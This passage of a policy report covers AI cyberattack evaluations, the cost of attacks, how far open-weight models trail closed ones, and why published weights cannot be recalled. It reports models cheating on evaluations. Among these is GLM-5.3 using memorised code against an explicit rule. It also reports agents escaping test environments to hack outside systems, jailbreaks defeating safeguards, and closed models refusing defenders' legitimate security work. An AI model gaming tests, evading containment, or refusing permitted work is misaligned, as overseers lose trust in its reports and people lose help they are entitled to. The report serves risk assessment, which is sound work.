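| GPT-5.5, May update | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
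| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 runs on The Last Ones and the earlier one in 3 of 10, but their intervals overlap substantially. Randomly dividing the 20 runs into two groups of ten would split the nine successes 6–3 or more unevenly 37% of the time, so the rise is weak evidence of improvement on its own. The better evidence is that the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not.

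Chance is much less likely to explain the Zero Energy results. The published accounts don't give the number of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, but even with only three, a model with a true success rate of 72%, the bottom of GPT-6 Astra's interval, would fail them all only about 2% of the time. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

For an attacker, the exact success rate can matter less than the cost per success, which AISI and Irregular calculate by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. An attempt using 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. At that price, each success costs about $1,200 if the model succeeds 7% of the time, $280 at 30% and $130 at 65%. An organised criminal group could afford any of these, provided that failed attempts don't expose it.

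More attempts would narrow the intervals, but the tests would still cover few ranges. If a model finished The Last Ones in 30 of 100 attempts, its interval would shrink to about 21–40%, but testers would still know its success rate on only one network. AISI has since built more ranges, including three on which it compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, but Zero Energy's results so far come from a single company's models. Other testers found models less dependable in mid-2026. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents an open set of ranges, reports that results varied a lot from run to run and that models struggled with long chains of steps after gaining access.

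### What the ranges leave out

None of AISI's three ranges has a security team watching the network or responding to attacks. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defences, so a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Zero Energy does have automatic protection on its machines. The results therefore don't show whether a model could stay hidden long enough to finish an attack.

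Other tests suggest that models are weaker at staying hidden. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% success on individual network-attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. The two models were nearly equal at evading detection, at 52% and 51%. *AgentCyberRange* also reports that models left warning signs when they faced defences. These results are reasons to expect lower success rates against a watchful defender, but only an experiment could show how much lower. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that testers include active defenders, and AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its evaluations.

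Zero Energy was also easier in some respects than its designers intended. A configuration mistake gave the models too much access to internal systems at the start. They had no login details, but AISI judges that they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. Some built-in Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The next version will include starting points both outside and inside the network to show how much the foothold helped.

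The simulated network's small size could have made the attack easier or harder. Most companies' networks are larger, use cloud services, and have real users and old equipment, all of which give an attacker more to search through but also more possible ways in.

These details help to explain why Irregular and AISI appear to disagree. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong and carefully configured defences. AISI judged that its own results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the top tier of the company's risk framework. Under that framework, a model reaches the top tier if it can produce working exploits for unknown vulnerabilities in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level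 goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion, and whether it counts as a hardened target depends partly on how serious one considers the mistake in its setup and its missing protections. It is at least much better defended than the networks on which AISI tested models in the spring.

AISI ran these tests without the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. But testing this way is more useful for the argument about open-weight models, because attackers can run them without most of their safeguards.

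Testers also have to check how a model reached its goal before counting the run as a success. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### More capability from the same model

A model's measured capability can rise without the release of a new model, as it did between the two versions of Mythos Preview, which had the same name and which AISI tested within weeks of each other. A better scaffold can also raise it. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished when the US consulting firm tested the models on breaking into a live network, but that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap between it and the other models.

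The simplest way to get more out of a model is to give it a larger token budget. In March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* showed that models could solve about 8% of the institute's single tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Before November 2025, models usually stopped making progress early because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure, so a larger budget mostly led to more wasted work. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

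Range attacks depend on the token budget even more than single tasks do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute had tested by mid-2026 could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On those results, ten attempts at 10 million tokens each would all fail, even though together they use as many tokens as one attempt at 100 million. Longer tasks generally need more tokens. AISI found that a task that takes a person a minute uses thousands, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week's work would use billions.

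A larger token budget adds little once a model has nearly finished an attack, and it may not help a model that lacks a necessary skill. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on The Last Ones, and three were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because the remaining steps were beyond it. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had also levelled off, but at a high number of steps. These results qualify the earlier finding of no plateau, which came from models that were still far from the end of the range.

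### Rules that apply at release

This is a problem for any rule that depends on a test at release, because the test covers one checkpoint with a particular scaffold and budget, and users may later have a better checkpoint or scaffold, or a larger budget. AISI and Irregular illustrate the risk with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A law that imposed extra duties on models that succeed at least 20% of the time would exempt this model if it were tested with the smaller budget and cover it if it were tested with the larger one.

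Small samples make the problem worse. If the law instead covered any model that finished a certain range in at least five of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60% would still have about a one-in-six chance of finishing fewer than five and not being covered.

Testers also have little time before a release. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI spent four days, 10 to 13 November, testing an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched later that month. A model as slow as GPT-6 Astra could make only two typical attempts in four days if it made them one after the other, so testers have to run many copies at once.

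A better rule would specify the budget and require new tests when the developer changes the model substantially or when better scaffolds appear. A single test before release can't cover scaffolds that nobody has written yet. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives a reliable answer. Repeating a test is fairly cheap once the range exists. Zero Energy took five months to build, but twelve runs on it at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. Developers would probably object, fairly, that they can't plan a product around a rule that might apply to it later.

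Only tests done before an open-weight model is published can prevent its release, so they have to allow for everything users may do with the weights afterwards. AISI's figures suggest how large that allowance should be. For the most capable models it had tested by mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the cyber time horizon at 80% success from about two hours to 14. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, frontier models would take about 13 months to make the same gain. As the price of tokens falls, more attackers will be able to afford the larger budget.

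## Which systems can be corrected after release

If testers miss something before a release, how much that matters depends on what the developer can do afterwards. Suppose they discover in March that a model released in January helps attackers far more than anyone had thought. The developer of a closed model can add a filter that week or switch the model off. If the weights are public, the developer can do neither for the copies people already have. The argument's third premise depends on this difference.

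A system can be corrected after release if someone can still do four things for all its users: see how they use it, update it, refuse to serve a particular person, and withdraw it altogether. AISI lists much the same powers for closed developers, and warns that publishing the weights ends them permanently. A developer with these powers may still overlook misuse or react too late.

### The four powers

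Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes access to models as a spectrum, from systems a company uses only internally to releases of weights, data and code together. Zhang places the critical boundary where the weights become public.

A developer can keep an open-weight model's weights private for the first few weeks, as happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but at first gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. It then published them under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files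 for almost any purpose.

| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model before its weights are public | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| See use | Yes | Yes | Only on the developer's own service |
| Update for everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuse a user | Yes, though a banned user may return under another name | Yes, with the same weakness | Only on the developer's own service |
| Withdraw | Yes | Yes, until publication | No |

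A closed developer can check users' requests for signs of misuse, though it may struggle to interpret them because testing one's own network and attacking someone else's can involve very similar requests. After publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai can still monitor customers of its own service, but it can't see the requests of people who run the model on private hardware.

Closed developers need to be able to update their models because their safeguards often fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its refusals on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can patch these models for all their customers at once, though they may soon have to do it again. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in a November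 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still bypass models' safeguards about half the time.

The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a safer version, but users have less reason to install it than an ordinary security patch, which protects whoever installs it. A stronger safeguard restricts what users can do, so the people it is meant to stop have the most reason to keep the old version.

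A developer that keeps its model's weights private can refuse users by banning accounts or asking customers to prove who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A developer that publishes the weights can forbid criminal use in the licence, but people willing to break into computers are unlikely to comply.

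Developers of closed models can also withdraw them quickly. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 after the US government restricted the model.

During its two-week delay, Z.ai had all four powers over GLM-5.3 and could still have cancelled publication. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company listed the protections it had added: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights that people later downloaded. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

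### Why nobody can recall published weights

If Z.ai decided that publishing GLM-5.3 had been a mistake, and Hugging Face and every other large host deleted the files, people who already had copies could still use them. Nobody has a complete list of these people, because hosts' download records don't include someone who got the files from a colleague.

Each faulty car returned in a recall reduces the danger a little, but a recall of model weights can fail if even one copy remains, because that copy can be duplicated without limit. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9% deleted it on request, ten copies would be left, and any of the ten owners could post the files again. The people who ignored the request would probably include those the recall was meant to stop.

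Modified versions make the search harder. Bengio and colleagues noted in their 2025 update that people had already adapted many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. To remove GLM-5.3 completely, a host would also have to find every modified version, which may have a different name and no longer match the original files.

The developer can't build a reliable off switch into released weights, because weights are numbers rather than a program, and the user chooses whether the software that runs them checks for permission. A government could make it a crime to keep a copy. That would stop most businesses from using the model and give prosecutors an extra charge, but it would have the least effect on criminals, who are already breaking the law, often from another country.

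### Stolen, copied and resold models

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer keeps all four powers over its own customers but has none over the thief. One copy of a model can therefore be correctable while another is not. Correction also depends on security, because a developer that can't protect its weights may lose its powers over a copy without knowing it. Theft is not always as bad as publication, because the police may still find the few copies that exist if the thief keeps the weights secret. Nobody can recall the weights once the thief posts them online.

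A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training a new model on its outputs. This is called distillation. The original developer can ban accounts it catches collecting outputs, but it can't take back what they have already collected, and withdrawing the original model has no effect on the new one. The new model can be corrected only if its own developer keeps the weights private, so some of a closed model's abilities can spread to models that no one can correct.

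People disagree about how much of recent open-weight models' performance comes from distillation. Lawfare quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 could "be explained away by distillation". His view deserves some weight because closed developers like OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. If Ball is right, open-weight models would keep improving even if closed developers stopped all distillation.

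Illicitly resold access is a milder problem. A reseller opens accounts with the developer of a closed model and sells access to people the developer would have refused. The requests still go through the developer's machines, so it can read them, filter them, and update or withdraw the model. But it loses most of its power to refuse users, because it doesn't know who is behind each request and the reseller can replace banned accounts. The developer can make this slower and more expensive by checking customers' identities.

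### A model too large for most people to run

Some published models need far more hardware than most people own. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) puts GLM-5.2's base model at 700 billion parameters, or weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 700 gigabytes of memory, more than twenty times what a top gaming graphics card has. According to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that critics of open weights overlook this, and that people who download a model can't match its real-world performance without the computing power and tools to run it.

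Most users of such a model rent it from a hosting company, and the host has some of the powers that the developer gave up. It can monitor its customers, ban them or stop offering the model. If all the large hosts worked together, they could restrict a large share of the model's users.

But a well-organised attacker doesn't need a host that offers the model. US government testers at CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). They used a compressed version that stores each weight in half the space. It reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two tests, so compression reduced performance little. Using the model is also affordable. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

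A model's large size keeps casual users from running it for a while, but doesn't make it correctable after release. As hardware improves, more people will be able to run it. Lawfare advises governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer.

### An unreleased model that reaches the internet

An unreleased model has no customers to monitor or ban. If it gains access to the internet during training, the developer can stop it by halting the training and shutting the model down, as long as every copy runs on the developer's machines.

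The four powers depend on the developer holding every copy and controlling where the copies run, so the definition also includes this condition. If a model with internet access copied its weights to an outside computer, its developer would have the same problem as after a theft.

Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers all disclosed cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had all four powers over their closed models.

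How far a closed model can be corrected after release depends on how well the developer guards the weights, how much it knows about its customers, and how quickly it notices and stops a problem. A model whose weights have been published can hardly be corrected at all. Hosting companies have most of the little control that remains, and only over people who rely on them to run the model.

### Safeguards in GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

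Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can train it to refuse harmful requests. In 2026 tests, this did little to stop recent open-weight models from helping with cyberattacks. AISI reported in July that its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were "largely unimpeded" by safeguards. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, but this did not hold up the testing.

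The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same benchmark with it.

CAISI's results were more mixed. Its testers gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. They also gave it ten tasks that required developing a working exploit but didn't state a malicious purpose, and it never refused. GLM-5.2's safeguards therefore seem to respond mainly to what users say they intend. This probably explains the SaferAI result too, if its tasks also didn't state a malicious purpose.

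CAISI also treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It tested GLM-5.2 with the refusal training in place, but people who run the weights themselves can remove that training. Even a model that refused every request in such a test might offer little protection after publication. Refusals still help because they can stop people who lack the skill or patience to modify a model.

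In September, Anthropic's researchers tested the newer model, GLM-5.3, and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that attackers can do considerably more with GLM-5.3 because its safeguards are so weak, but that defenders can also benefit from the model.

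Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed Claude's defences, and its researchers chose the attacks, so the comparison may favour Claude. Far.ai's findings on Grok and Gemini also show that closed models' safeguards can fail badly. But the result for GLM-5.3 is consistent with what SaferAI and two government institutes, none of which sells a rival model, found with its predecessor. The finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak is therefore well supported, though the exact percentages still need independent checking.

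### Safeguards that survive modification

Published weights would be less dangerous if developers could build in safeguards that users could not remove. Researchers have tried several methods, including unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, and changing how the model represents certain concepts internally so that it can no longer use them properly. Bengio and colleagues judged the whole field immature in 2025. They reported that other researchers had reversed unlearning with few resources, and that people with the right technical skills could often reverse the changes to internal concepts as well.

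Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, seems more promising. Some evidence suggests that this resists later modification better. A user would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model, rather than uncover knowledge the model already has. However, training sets are so large that developers can't be sure they have removed everything.

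Filtering training data also seems better suited to biology than to cybersecurity. A developer can leave out much of the specialist literature on dangerous viruses without most customers noticing. Offensive cyber capability, however, depends heavily on general programming skill, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues give strong coding ability as an example of a skill that is valuable for legitimate work but can be misused in cyberattacks. A developer could still remove material specifically about exploits, but a model that understands software well might rediscover some of it, and the filtered model would be less useful to defenders.

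By July 2026 AISI still knew of no approach that guaranteed safety for open-weight models, though it thought that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. Some companies now offer separate safety tools. The French developer Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. It could help a business run an open-weight model responsibly, but it would not stop attackers, because they would not install it.

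### The case for openness

The properties that make published weights hard to control also make them useful. They give users privacy and a model that nobody can take away, and they support safety research whose methods closed developers often adopt, according to Bengio and colleagues. Zhang adds that open weights spread power more widely. Whoever can correct a system also controls it, and not everyone trusts the few companies and governments in that position.

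The best-known example of openness helping defenders comes from Hugging Face, one of the victims of the escaped agents. OpenAI's models broke into its systems by accident in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that leading US models declined to help Hugging Face investigate because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a smaller case, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including one to scan a program for weaknesses.

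The Hugging Face case shows that safeguards can harm defenders, because a filter that can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker must either block both or risk helping the attacker. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* goes further, treating the case as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier.

Closed developers could correct this failure by giving known defenders versions of their models that refuse less. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for access. It may also have good reasons not to depend on the developer. Hugging Face had an unusually strong reason, because the models that had attacked it belonged to a leading closed developer.

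The case is a weaker argument for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was behind the best closed models when Hugging Face used it, but it was good enough for the job. Defenders might therefore get much of this benefit from open-weight models that stay well behind the frontier.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, claims more broadly that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. Papadatos concludes that developers should not publish models with dangerous capabilities. The Hugging Face investigation can't settle the disagreement, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and one defender's success doesn't show which side gained more from the model's release.

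## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In most 2026 tests of security work, open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. Estimates for individual models vary more, and those for GLM-5.3 range from two to eight months. They vary partly because the tests differ and partly because people calculate the lag differently.

### How to count the months

To measure the lag, a tester runs an open-weight model on a set of tasks and finds the earliest closed model that did about as well:

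lag = date of the open-weight model − date of the closed model it matches

The lag between Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on which dates are compared. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and AISI later judged K3.1 Pro comparable to it. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. The lag is about four months if measured to the October release and about five if measured to the weights. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes Mythos 5 as a frontier model from six months ago, which is also right because AISI published its results in December. The date of the weights is the best one for an argument about models that no one can withdraw, since Moonshot could have cancelled publication until then.

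The choice of closed model matters as much. Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 improved only modestly in security benchmarks on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. If Mythos Preview could do as well as Mythos 5 on the same ranges, K3.1 Pro's lag is about seven months instead of five. Open-weight models' scores also often fall between those of two closed models. Matching them to the weaker one gives a longer lag, because it usually came out earlier.

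The time since closed models first reached the level of the best open-weight model also varies. It drops when a stronger open-weight model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. A four-month lag at release can therefore become a six-month lag even if open-weight developers are working just as quickly.

### Closer on short tasks than on long attacks

AISI's July study tested models on both single tasks and simulated networks. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 single tasks. Eighteen of these suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for experts with at least ten years of it. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches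 when it used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, so the result doesn't depend on the lower limit.

On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, both models were further behind. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model on security. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than the four to seven months that AISI gives as its main result.

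AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than single tasks. The step counts also don't show why a model stalled. It may have lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag could be slightly shorter.

CAISI reached the same four-month figure for GLM-5.2 using a different method. It combined results from several security benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On its scale, 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a model's chance of success from 50% to about 91%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 in security skills and with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability.

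A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. ExploitBench, one of CAISI's benchmarks, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores a model on how many of 16 milestones towards a full exploit it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, both closed models from April, only two months before GLM-5.2. The best models had improved sharply that spring, so an open-weight model could match the best from February and still score far below those from April.

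### Kimi K3

The same difficulty appears within a single study of Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested together in July 2026. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. None of K3's 41 attempts reached the most serious outcome, in which attackers can run their own code on the target. The leading models reached it in an average of 20 of 41 attempts.

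On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16, which suggests that K3 lags by about five months. But K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which no closed model had done before Mythos Preview in April. By that standard, the lag was only three months.

An attacker can usually expect a model's average result, but one who keeps trying might match its best. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one success that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it initial access. They called the assessment preliminary. K3's place on CAISI's capability scale is also less certain than the other models' places because it is based only on ExploitBench.

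### GLM-5.3 and its memorised code

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Mythos 5 was two months older, so the lag on this test was at most two months. These were Z.ai's own results, and Axios reports that the company had trained the model for this skill by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

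The lag was longer for writing exploits. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. That suggests a lag of about four months, if Z.ai and CAISI ran the benchmark in similar ways. Anthropic's researchers also found the two models close in exploit tests (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026), so Z.ai isn't the only source for the improvement. In a September assessment that Fasano and colleagues quote, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

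Epoch AI's index, which combines many security benchmarks, shows a longer lag. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3's score in October matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Training a model for one kind of task raises its score less on a combined index than on a benchmark of that task alone.

Irregular's results suggest an even longer lag. The company tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios that require a model to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once and refused none. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading models. Irregular had first seen similar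 progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which would make the lag about eight months. This estimate is rough because GPT-5.2 may not have completed the same scenarios.

Irregular also checked how GLM-5.3 reached its answers. In one set of tests, it planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted fault without analysing the program. Those tests did not forbid this, but in a separate set Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to get correct answers.

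These tests were separate from the 13 attack scenarios, so the cheating doesn't undermine the three successes. But it is a reason to doubt scores on public code, possibly including CyberGym, whose vulnerabilities are already known. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, so memorisation makes the lag look too short only if it helps open-weight models more.

GLM-5.3 can also do work whose answers it could not have memorised. Z.ai says the model and its partners' security researchers found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old. In an independent test, Epoch AI's researchers gave the model public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

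### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

AISI's December test directly compared Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Both models used the same scaffold and tools, with no internet access. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers. K3.1 Pro could therefore have lost points by refusing tasks, but it refused none.

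On a small company network called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

Each model made only ten attempts, so Mythos 5 could be a much better or much worse attacker than the other model and still get these results. The similar results on the harder version make a large difference less likely. The Zero Energy results add little evidence, because two models of quite different ability can both fail a test that is too hard for them.

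K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier in general ability. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that it scored 55 on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index of general tests, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Yet GPT-6 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 11 of its finished runs. A government that used general rankings to judge the danger of open-weight models would have thought K3.1 Pro was more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

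| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model or level it matched | Lag to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 single tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined security scale | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, 70 single tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, CyberGym | Mythos 5 | 2 months at most |
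| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, combined security index | Earlier closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, 13 attack scenarios | GPT-5.2 (rough match) | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new ranges | Mythos 5 | 4 months |

GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 trail closed models by the longest time on attacks with many dependent steps. Kimi K3 is an exception, since it completed a whole network attack but never a full exploit on ExploitBench. The pattern probably reflects what each developer trained its model to do, as well as how hard the tasks are.

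### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI is the only one of these testers to have published figures for both 2025 and 2026 on how far open-weight models trail closed ones in security. It found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and a shorter lag of four to seven months in July 2026. That December, it said the gap had "broadly held".

Other results fit the longer lag in 2025. That year CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in November. It scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test that uses real vulnerabilities, and 40.0% on Cybench. Claude Opus 4, more than five months older, scored higher on both, with 66.7% and 46.9%. Lyptus Research estimated that GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

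Epoch AI's estimates of general ability don't show the same narrowing. It estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Its estimate of six to seven months for security came from a single model in October. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so comparing that estimate with AISI's July figure gives only weak evidence that the lag grew.

The lag can also shorten without any narrowing of the difference in capability. Suppose the frontier's time horizon doubles every d months and is always R times the open-weight horizon. Then

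lag = d × log₂(R)

If R stays at 2, the lag always equals one doubling time, so the fall in AISI's estimate of the doubling time would by itself shorten the lag from 8 months to 4.7. AISI measured a similar drop in the lag. Open-weight developers might therefore have kept pace with a faster frontier without getting closer to it in capability.

### What a steady lag means

The capability available to attackers keeps growing even if open-weight models stay a fixed time behind closed ones. If horizons double every 4.7 months and the lag is six months, the frontier's horizon is always 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, times the open-weight one.

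| Time | Frontier horizon | Open-weight horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| After one year | 11.7 hours | 4.8 hours | 6.9 hours |
| After two years | 68.9 hours | 28.4 hours | 40.5 hours |

In this example, the closed models' lead grows from about one hour to seven over a year, but by the end of that year anyone can download a model with more than twice the horizon that the frontier had at the start. An organisation would be more exposed, despite the wider lead, if its defences could cope with the half-hour tasks of an earlier open-weight model but not with tasks of nearly five hours.

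The same lag in months means a bigger difference in capability when progress is faster. If the horizon doubled every eight months, a six-month lag would put the frontier ahead by a factor of only 1.7.

### What the models cost to run

In AISI's July tests, open-weight models cost less than the closed models they matched. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an attacker's costs could differ.

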